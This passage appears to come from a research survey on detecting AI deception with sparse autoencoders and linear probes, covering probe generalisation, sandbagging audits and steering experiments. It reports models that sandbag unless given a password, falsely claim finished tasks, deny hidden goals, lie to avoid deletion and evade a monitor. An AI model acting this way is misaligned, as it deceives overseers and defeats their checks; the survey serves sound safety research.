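In the discussion of the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He said this could be false however good SAEs are. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, he would not expect a classifier on a few of those concepts to generalise much better than a dense probe.

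The DeepMind team had partly reached the same conclusion, writing in the post that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. An SAE can represent an accidental cue, such as a question mark that appears only in the harmless examples, as cleanly as it represents danger. Limiting a classifier to 20 features does not ensure that those features will still be useful on new prompts.

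One of the post's authors replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it still counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. This author would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concept. The author also said that the team changed direction because of several failed applications and known flaws of SAEs, and that this experiment was only one of the reasons.

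Marks's argument is a strong objection to the results with one feature or 20. It also applies to most of the evidence from the 113 datasets, which comes from classifiers on 16 or 128 features. It does not explain why the probe on the reconstruction lost 0.048 out of distribution, since that probe had no limit on the number of features and the loss comes from the SAE itself.

Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on a small scale, using a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the probes' AUROC when the inputs changed. Automatically generated labels are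 often wrong, so people who inspected the features themselves might do better.

Another commenter thought it unfair to start with a human definition of harm and then look for it in the model. The model's concept might overlap almost completely with the human one but still differ in the cases that matter for a benchmark. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, because an SAE should have an advantage there if its features are the concepts the model uses.

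### Detection without examples of harm

All these comparisons give the classifier labelled examples of what it should find, which suits a linear probe best. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains detectors only on safe examples, about 206,000 of them, and flags whatever looks unusual. It tests the detectors on hateful language, adversarial attacks and requests for harmful content, using six models that include gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B. The models are recent, but the SAEs use the original ReLU design with a penalty on the sum of feature activations.

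The simpler of their two methods groups the safe examples by their SAE features and keeps the most frequently active features. It then measures how far a new example is from the centre of the nearest group. The other method learns a separate set of features and small adjustments to the SAE for each group, and flags examples that the adjusted SAE reconstructs badly.

Averaged over the five larger models, the two SAE methods had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909. The best method on raw activations, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the safe examples, had 0.903. A weaker method, based on distance to group centres, improved from 0.692 with raw activations to 0.806 with SAE features. So an SAE can make activations easier to work with when there are no labels, but a good statistical model of the raw activations did almost as well.

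A linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored much higher, at 0.972 to 0.993 on the same five models. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 91% to 96% of unsafe examples, compared with 26% to 72% for the SAE methods. These figures are for types of harm in the probe's training data, while the case for unsupervised detection depends on types that are missing from it.

The unsupervised detectors also tended to mistake harmless text on new topics for unsafe text. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the safe examples, the simpler SAE method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On some models, it rated the new harmless text as more suspicious than the unsafe text. Adjusting the scores for each group with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised its AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986.

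The more elaborate SAE method averaged 0.984 over all six models after the same adjustment, compared with 0.952 for the mixture method on raw activations and 0.971 for the supervised probe. This is the best result for SAEs among these comparisons, but it requires a small sample of the new harmless text and some unsafe examples, so the method now needs labels.

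## How reliable are linear probes for deception?

Linear probes can rank deceptive responses above honest ones almost perfectly, but mostly when the test data resembles their training data. On unfamiliar kinds of deception, their AUROCs have ranged from nearly 1 to well below chance. Even a probe with an excellent AUROC can miss most deception at a threshold strict enough for routine monitoring. Larger and more varied training sets have helped, although some of the best recent results come from nonlinear probes.

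### Near-perfect scores on Llama-3.3-70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point. It compares two training sets for probes. The first contains contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, the same kind of data used to train the RepEng probe in the Among Us study. The second contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

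Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

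That 1% comes from chats unrelated to deception. An honest trading agent that discusses confidential tips with its manager may well score higher than a chat about recipes, so the probe could raise far more false alarms where it would be used. Al Zami and colleagues list deception-related scenarios among the cues that probes have mistaken for deception. They also set thresholds on Liars' Bench that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way, which included probes, caught half of the lies on any of the benchmark's four models.

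### Why probes fail on new kinds of deception

The worst failures on Liars' Bench involve models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's own probe, trained on instruction pairs and applied at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, far below chance. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at the model's middle layer. The better layer allowed the probe to rank the lies well, but it flagged none of them at the threshold set on ordinary chats.

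A probe can fail like this because its training data don't narrow down the possible directions enough. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries. With fewer training examples than entries, many different directions separate the two classes perfectly, and the fitting method can't identify which of them will still work on other data. Earlier probes have relied on negation, how probable the text was, and writing style.

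Simply varying the training data can fix some of these problems. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained the standard way were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models got larger. After Kumar added varied writing styles to the training data, the probes' mean AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4B and the 27B model. The apparent effect of model size had come from narrow training data. Style is easy to vary deliberately, but training data can't be made to cover every motive for deception or every form it might take, because nobody can list them all.

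### Choosing principal components from their descriptions

Yoo and Skapars developed the component-selection method mentioned earlier because their probe transferred poorly to new datasets. They had trained it for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then tested it on three other datasets from the same team. It had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading test but did much worse on insider-trading reports and sandbagging, as the table below shows. These scores are compatible with the near-perfect ones on the 70B model, but they show that the same kind of training data can produce a much weaker detector.

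Their repair uses principal components. The first component p₁ is the direction along which the training activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100. If x is an activation after rescaling, its coordinate on component k is pₖ·x, and a probe restricted to a chosen set S of components gives the score

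score = b + Σ aₖ(pₖ·x), summed over the components k in S

This is still a linear probe, with direction w = Σ aₖpₖ, but the fit cannot use components outside S, however well they separate the training examples.

The 100 components contained the necessary information, since probes trained on the target data using only these components scored 0.936 on the insider-trading reports and 0.869 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from each target to search for the components that most helped a role-play probe. About 15 components were enough to reach 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. A monitor for new kinds of deception would lack these labels, so the scores from this search are best read as an upper bound.

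To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight training texts with the highest coordinates on each component and the eight with the lowest. That model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how well the difference should carry over to other situations. No rating exceeded 6, and they kept the 19 components rated 6 in two separate runs.

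| Role-play probe uses | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions therefore closed 78% of the gap on the reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Using fewer inputs does not explain the gain, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse. Ranking components by how heavily the original probe weighted them didn't help either. The probe had evidently relied on the components that transferred badly. These results come from one layer of one model and one training set. An AUROC of 0.662 is also still too low for a useful sandbagging detector.

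### An audit in which nobody trusted the probes

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of whether probes help people identify models that deliberately underperform. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models. Two of them, called Cedar and Oak, had learned to imitate a weaker model on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of the five.

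The blue team trained its probes using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In each training example, the model was told to play an honest or dishonest character and was then given a true or false statement. Cedar and Oak were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which the original probes had performed very well.

The probes worked on Cedar, except in noughts and crosses, where good moves tended to score as more deceptive than deliberate blunders. Cedar's deception scores were high across many evaluations, both in absolute terms and compared with a trusted reference model. Later analysis showed that the scores fell when the password was supplied, and not just because Cedar then gave more correct answers.

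The probes failed on Oak. The final-layer probe's scores had no interpretable pattern, and Oak's probes did not indicate more deception when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password. Oak and the benign model Baobab both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and these habits triggered the probes in both models. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to subtract the effect.

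A third problem was that the benign model Maple looked suspicious when the blue team compared each model's scores with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set.

The blue team had one useful check. They told each model to sandbag and looked at whether its deception scores rose as its performance fell. This led them to discard Oak's probes, but they did not trust the remaining probes enough to act on the correct signal from Cedar. They gave Cedar a 25% chance of being a sandbagger and each benign model a chance above 90%, and declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment. They were right about only one of the five models, Oak, and mainly because of evidence from prompting.

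Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. The red team was also free to build confusing behaviors into its models, although it could not train them against the probes, whereas Cundy and Gleave did train models against their lie detector. The audit is better evidence of how useful probes are to an auditor than of how accurate they are. A probe score is hard to act on unless the auditor knows how the probe behaves on honest versions of the same model, and an untrusted model may have no honest version.

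### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

The probe in *AgentDecept* had a high AUROC but a low detection rate. The benchmark's tasks are everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, carried out in simulated applications under some pressure. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. Another language model compared such reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done.

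The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained a linear probe on that model's activations rather than the agents' own. Each run's score was the highest probe score on any of the agent's tokens. The AUROC of 0.979 comes from 37 Gemini runs with explicit false claims and 295 without. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught all 37.

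Detection is counted per run, while the false positive rate is the share of neutral turns that the probe flags. The benchmark's runs last 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a probe with a 1% false positive rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and a probe with a 5% rate would flag 56%.

The number of useful alarms also depends on how common deception is. If π is the share of turns that are deceptive, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

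πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 turns, 100 deceptive and 9,900 honest. The assumed 1% share is reasonable for agents under pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were judged deceptive in 15% of its runs on the benchmark, and if each of those 16-turn runs had one misleading turn, about 0.9% of all turns would be misleading. Suppose also that both reported detection rates apply to single turns and carry over unchanged to the new data.

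| Detection rate and false positive rate | Deceptive turns caught | Honest turns flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% at 1%, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 18.9% at 1%, as in *AgentDecept* | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 56.8% at 2%, as in *AgentDecept* | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 100% at 5%, as in *AgentDecept* | 100 | 495 | 17% |

Even for the detector with the best figures, about half the flags would be wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 turns were deceptive, about 9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 2% for the *AgentDecept* probe at the 1% setting. One such flag is not enough evidence to shut down an agent or accuse a model of lying.

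The same results are more promising if a flag only triggers a closer check. At the 5% setting, a reviewer would read 595 turns instead of 10,000 and still find all 100 deceptive ones, provided that the detection rate holds on more than 37 runs.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

Most of the probes so far were trained on one or two narrow datasets. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues released a much larger one called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The transcripts come from 28 task families, and no family contributes more than 8,000. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

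The positive examples are *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if the context clearly establishes it, if the model reliably says it without pressure to say otherwise, or if its training instilled the belief. Most of the training data use the first kind of evidence. If a tool reports that a file is missing and the assistant says it found the file, the transcript alone shows the falsehood, so the same example can train a probe for any competent model.

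About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply. The reply is false if it is "No" after an honest answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising a suspicious topic.

The follow-up question is also useful when the probe is in operation. The researchers often write both possible replies for the model and subtract one score from the other:

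contrast = score(reply that denies lying) − score(reply that admits lying)

If the model has lied, the denial is another falsehood and the admission is true, and the reverse holds if the model was honest. Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic and the earlier prompt, largely cancels out.

Probe performance was still improving at the full training set size. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probes caught more of the harmful steps by agents with a hidden side task than did language models that monitored only the agents' visible actions.

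### The same denial, honest or false

A more demanding test is whether a probe can separate lies from honest statements with the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one case, two of these models denied having the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, a reader could only guess from the text which denials were lies. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

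The two models had been trained separately, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Another test avoids this problem by comparing one model's false denials of the goal it has with its true denials of goals it lacks. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to sandbag at mathematics. This is an advance on earlier work by Cooney and colleagues, which had found probes ineffective on seven of the eight models.

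The advance may not require a probe. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This method detected these lies about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC over the eight models of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test on models with no hidden goal. For Llama-3.3-70B, they had 78 lies and 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They then wrote the same denials of knowledge after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a linear direction for whether the model knew the answer. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies on two of four models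 and narrowly on a third. They used no model-written lies to build it, so a simple linear method can sometimes detect a lie by detecting that the model knows the answer it denies knowing.

### Do non-linear probes do better?

The hidden-goal results come from a small transformer with millions of parameters, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call the axial probe. They compare it with three other probes. The table gives the sizes of all four probes and their AUROCs for detecting hidden side tasks on Kimi K3, the model where the four differed most.

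| Probe | What it reads | Trainable parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | Last token, six layers | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network, averaged over layers | Last token, six layers | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | All tokens of the final exchange, six layers | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | All tokens of the final exchange, six layers | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

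The first two rows differ only in whether the probe is linear, so non-linearity added about 0.05 here. The other two probes also read more tokens, which may account for much of their further lead. On the other large models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other. They also did about equally well on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models answer falsely, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. When a model had changed its answer to match a planted hint, the two probes that read more tokens were consistently better. The linear probe is therefore often nearly as good as the others, but not always.

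Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used the null-space method and found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. A linear probe can add up the signals from all of these directions, so finding many of them does not by itself call for a non-linear probe.

A linear probe fails when the meaning of one signal depends on another. Let k be 1 if a model knows an answer and −1 if it doesn't, and let d be 1 if it denies knowing and −1 if it claims to know. The model lies when k and d are equal, either by denying knowledge it has or by claiming knowledge it lacks. A linear score uk + vd equals u + v and −(u + v) for the two kinds of lie, and u − v and −(u − v) for the two honest cases. Both pairs average zero, so no choice of u and v puts both lies above both honest cases. A non-linear probe can separate them by computing kd,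 which is 1 for lies and −1 for honest statements. If the model already stores something like this product along one direction, a linear probe can read it.

### Lies that the models told themselves

Many training sets consist of lies that someone else wrote and the model only read. If a model's activations differ when it is the one lying, a detector trained on the model's own lies should generalise better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than training linear probes, so the results are more relevant to the choice of training data than to the probing method.

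They induced lies in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. In one setting, a chess-playing model learns that it will be deleted if its rating gets too high, so it picks a bad move and defends it when challenged. In another, a company spokesperson blames a recall on packaging when the real concern is contamination.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, little better than asking the original model. Training on a more diverse mixture of lies didn't help. Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike, such as two kinds of claimed inability, but those trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

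This makes it unlikely that unnatural lies in the training data are the main reason detectors fail. It also conflicts with the FIBS results, where probes trained almost entirely on other models' text transferred well. The two studies differ in the detector, the size of the training set, the models and the test questions, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the conflict. Fine-tuning also changes the model used to recognise the lie, whereas training a probe doesn't.

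Incorrect labels may be part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said under a neutral prompt. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information, about 25% of the labels changed overall, and 46% changed in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier answers. If a random fifth of the labels in a balanced test were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.8. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a detector can score well by learning the pattern.

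### When is an answer really deceptive?

Better labelling may not solve this, because researchers do not always agree on what the right label is. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the shortage of clearly labelled examples is the field's main bottleneck. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

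Much deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring some nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have learned a habit of harsher wording. Cedar and Oak raise the same question, since a model that underperforms whenever a password is missing need not be trying to influence what anyone believes.

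Researchers can test this by changing the situation. If the dog's owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. Similarly, they could tell a model that its listener already knows the truth and see whether it still lies. Each scenario takes careful work, so it is hard to collect thousands of examples this way.

Role-play is one source of ambiguity. Another is that a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts something it said elsewhere may be lying in one conversation or sincere in both.

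FIBS avoids part of the problem by ignoring intent, but it still requires a judgement about what the model believes. One of the models with a hidden goal had learned to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when serving free users, in which case those denials are not lies and the probe was right not to flag them.

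They explain the failure on the mathematics sandbagger in a similar way and offer some evidence. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after an example of the hidden behaviour appeared in the conversation. The model may not have recognised its own goal until it saw the example. Another possible explanation is that the probe was trained on falsehoods that contradict the context, and the context contained nothing for the model's answers to contradict until the example was added.

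## Why might a feature that detects deception fail to change it?

A detector can rely on anything that accompanies deception, including information the model doesn't use to generate its text. Information is *decodable* if a classifier can recover it from the activations, and *causal* for a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. The simplest explanation for a failed steering test is that the feature carries decodable information about lying that isn't causal. Alternatively, the model may hold copies of the information elsewhere, the prompt may still encourage lying, the steering may be too weak or too strong, or the feature may track the model's role rather than its lies. There is some evidence for each explanation, but none from an experiment that compares them.

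### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two entries, x and y. Honest prompts give values near (0, 0) and deceptive prompts give values near (1, 1). A probe flags the text when x is above 0.5, and the model lies when y is above 0.5. The probe catches nearly every lie. If a researcher sets x to zero, a deceptive activation becomes (0, 1). The probe no longer flags it, but the model still lies because y is still above 0.5.

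Letting the probe use both numbers doesn't help much if it still relies mostly on x. Suppose x varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, and y with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best weight for each number is proportional to the difference in means divided by the variance. That gives 1/0.01 for x and 1/0.09 for y, a ratio of 9 to 1. The fitting method favors x because x is less noisy, and it has no information about which number affects the output.

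Steering against this probe's direction moves x nine times as far as y. Lowering y from 1 to 0.5 therefore lowers x from 1 to −3.5, far outside its normal range, which may break anything else in the model that depends on x. With a weaker push, the model still lies but the probe no longer detects it.

### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 1,600 factual statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and instructed it to judge them incorrectly. They took activations at layer 20 from the last prompt token, just before the model's one-word answer. Their probe, a direction w from earlier work, detects whether the statement in the prompt is true, not whether the model is about to lie. It separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 even under the deceptive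 instruction.

They then ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. A feature's alignment with the probe is |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. Its effect on the output is the average size of the slope

∂M/∂fᵢ, where M = score for "True" − score for "False"

This slope measures how much the model's preference for True changes when the feature's strength fᵢ changes slightly.

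The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small but real, since chance would produce fewer than one shared feature in the top 100.

The researchers ablated the same number of features from each of three groups: those that ranked high on both lists, those that ranked high only for the probe, and those chosen at random. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False". Ablating the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as ablating the shared ones, so, as in the two-number example, the features that most affected the detector were not the ones that most affected the answer.

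Further comparisons, averaged over five runs, complicate this picture.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the steepest slopes | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped more answers than removing any of these sets of 16 features. The information the probe decodes was therefore causal here, and the paper's title overstates its result. Choosing features by alignment alone failed because alignment ignores whether a feature is active. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ), its strength times its alignment, to the probe's score. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing, so ablating it does nothing, while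 one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 30 contributes 6. The set in the second row, which takes strength into account, flipped nearly three times as many answers as the most aligned features. Slopes have a similar weakness, since the output can be very sensitive to an inactive feature.

### Why the flips did not make the model honest

Even the causal features did not control honesty. In the 800-statement test mentioned earlier, the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. Ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The ablation therefore made the model follow the instruction more often.

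Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true. Removing them pushes every answer towards False, which corrects lies about false statements but creates lies about true ones. No push in a fixed direction can make such a model honest, because a feature that controlled honesty would have to push towards True for statements the model represents as true and towards False for those it represents as false.

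Much of the imbalance in the 86 to 4 split also comes from the model having answered True to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. If True and False answers had flipped at the same rate, the 90 flips would have split about 80 to 10. True answers did flip at a higher rate than False ones (12% against 4%).

Removing more features sometimes reduced the effect. When the researchers ablated the shared features cumulatively, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A steering test that uses one arbitrary number of features could therefore miss most of an effect.

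These results all concern one-word lies that the prompt asked for, in one model at one layer, and the lies serve no goal of the model's. Calling the output "coherent" also means little when the model only has to answer True or False. When a lie runs to several sentences, the model has more chances to recover from an edit, and the edit is more likely to damage the text.

### Input features and output features

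Arad and colleagues separate features that respond to something in the text from features that change what the model writes. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens it promotes most, which they estimate by passing its decoder direction straight through the model's output layer. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list.

For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They find the token in the list that the model now ranks highest and calculate

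P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. If amplifying a feature makes one of its tokens the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

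A feature from layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it moderately did not bring the word into the text, and steering strongly produced "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared. A feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Auto-labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe the first feature well but may be useless for the second.

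Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 roughly doubled steering success, raising the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding features at random did not help. This token count is a partly circular measure, because the output score uses the same tokens. AxBench is a fairer test because a language model rates the text. On AxBench, keeping features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing these scores with lower ones from the original benchmark. The filtered averages also appear to leave out the concepts whose features fell below the cutoff.

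The same filter would probably not find a feature that controls lying, because lying has no fixed list of tokens. The honest answer might be "Fascist" in one game and "I was in the kitchen" in another. A high output score for a feature labelled "honesty" would mean that it makes the model write about honesty, as the model did in the Among Us steering sample.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes pointer-like features, which support the same function in different contexts while the information involved changes. The paper borrows the term from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of some data. A feature for "give the false answer" would have to be pointer-like, promoting different words each time, so testing it on one neutral prompt would miss its effect.

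### Copies of the same information

A model may store the same information in several features, token positions or layers, so that removing one copy leaves enough for it to go on lying. Steering at one layer also doesn't change the activations that earlier layers computed for the prompt.

There is good evidence that decodable information is repeated. For example, Boxo and colleagues found many separate directions that a classifier can use to detect deception. But the model itself might use only one of these directions, or none.

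In Gemma 3 models, a probe limited to the direction of greatest variance had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one using the top five directions exceeded 0.90. Kumar also takes this as evidence that deception is spread over many dimensions, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe on five directions still combines them into a single direction w. The result shows that the useful direction is not the one with the most variance, but it doesn't show that the model holds several usable copies.

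Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small model (82 million parameters). In each of ten cycles, Kapelko ablated up to 50 SAE features associated with false statements, then trained the model on false statements again. A "deception score" fell after each ablation and recovered within a few rounds of training, while the model gradually got worse at predicting ordinary text. Kapelko concludes that the model has redundant representations of deception, but training on false statements can also build a new mechanism. The score measures how strongly SAE features respond to false text, not how often the model lies. Kapelko acknowledges that the study has no comparison with random features.

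SAEs can cause a related problem by splitting one concept into several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with the features most correlated with a behaviour did not work best, and that features close to a probe's direction tended to steer comparably well. This seems to conflict with the weak results for probe-aligned features in Gemma. One possible reason is that steering adds a direction whether or not the feature is active, whereas ablation can only remove what is already there.

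Some of a model's information about deception may be missing from the SAE's features. In a side experiment, Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe for code that cheats on its tests, using Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 26% of the probe's score, and the error term accounted for the other 74%. Ablating 50 well-chosen features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the real activations. If a model's information about lying is split this way, ablating features can leave most of it intact.

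### A prompt that keeps giving a reason to lie

Steering competes with the prompt, because the model can retrieve its role and goal from there each time it generates a token.

The best evidence that context can override steering comes from Llama-3.3-70B, the same model as in the failed steering tests on hidden-role games. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain everyday and technical subjects while they steered it with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they asked about probability while steering with a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on. Such explicit and successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. Without steering, the model made no restarts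 in 7,892 responses.

McKenzie and colleagues then measured how much the text already written helped the model stay on topic. Steered continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text, and 54.5 in the model's own text after a restart. So having on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the recovery. When they told the model in the prompt to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses instead of 7.4%.

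A prompt with a strong reason to deceive could therefore plausibly undo steering towards honesty, but this evidence is indirect. The features were chosen to be irrelevant to the question, visible restarts were rare, and McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards honesty as an open question. A lying impostor also wouldn't need to notice that anything was wrong.

### Steering that is too weak or too strong

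A feature can appear to have no effect because the researcher didn't try the right steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering did little and strong steering produced incoherent text, with useful effects in between. They calibrated each feature separately, because using the same strength for all of them produced gibberish with some features and hardly any effect with others. In Among Us, where strengths tried by hand took the model from normal play to hallucination, the useful range may have been narrow or may not have existed.

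A null result can be inconclusive, as a study of medical errors shows. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of them in danger. The model recognised the danger in 65 cases and missed it in 79, yet a linear probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They then set 20 danger-related SAE features to the average strength those features had in the cases the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Doubling the strength or using random features made no difference.

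Basu and colleagues treat this as a failure of SAE steering, but if steering random features also changed nothing, the edit may have been too small to affect any answer. In that case, the test can't show whether the danger features are causal. The SAE was also unusual in that it was trained on only 62,662 activations and had about 1,455 features active on each token, so 20 features were a small part of the total.

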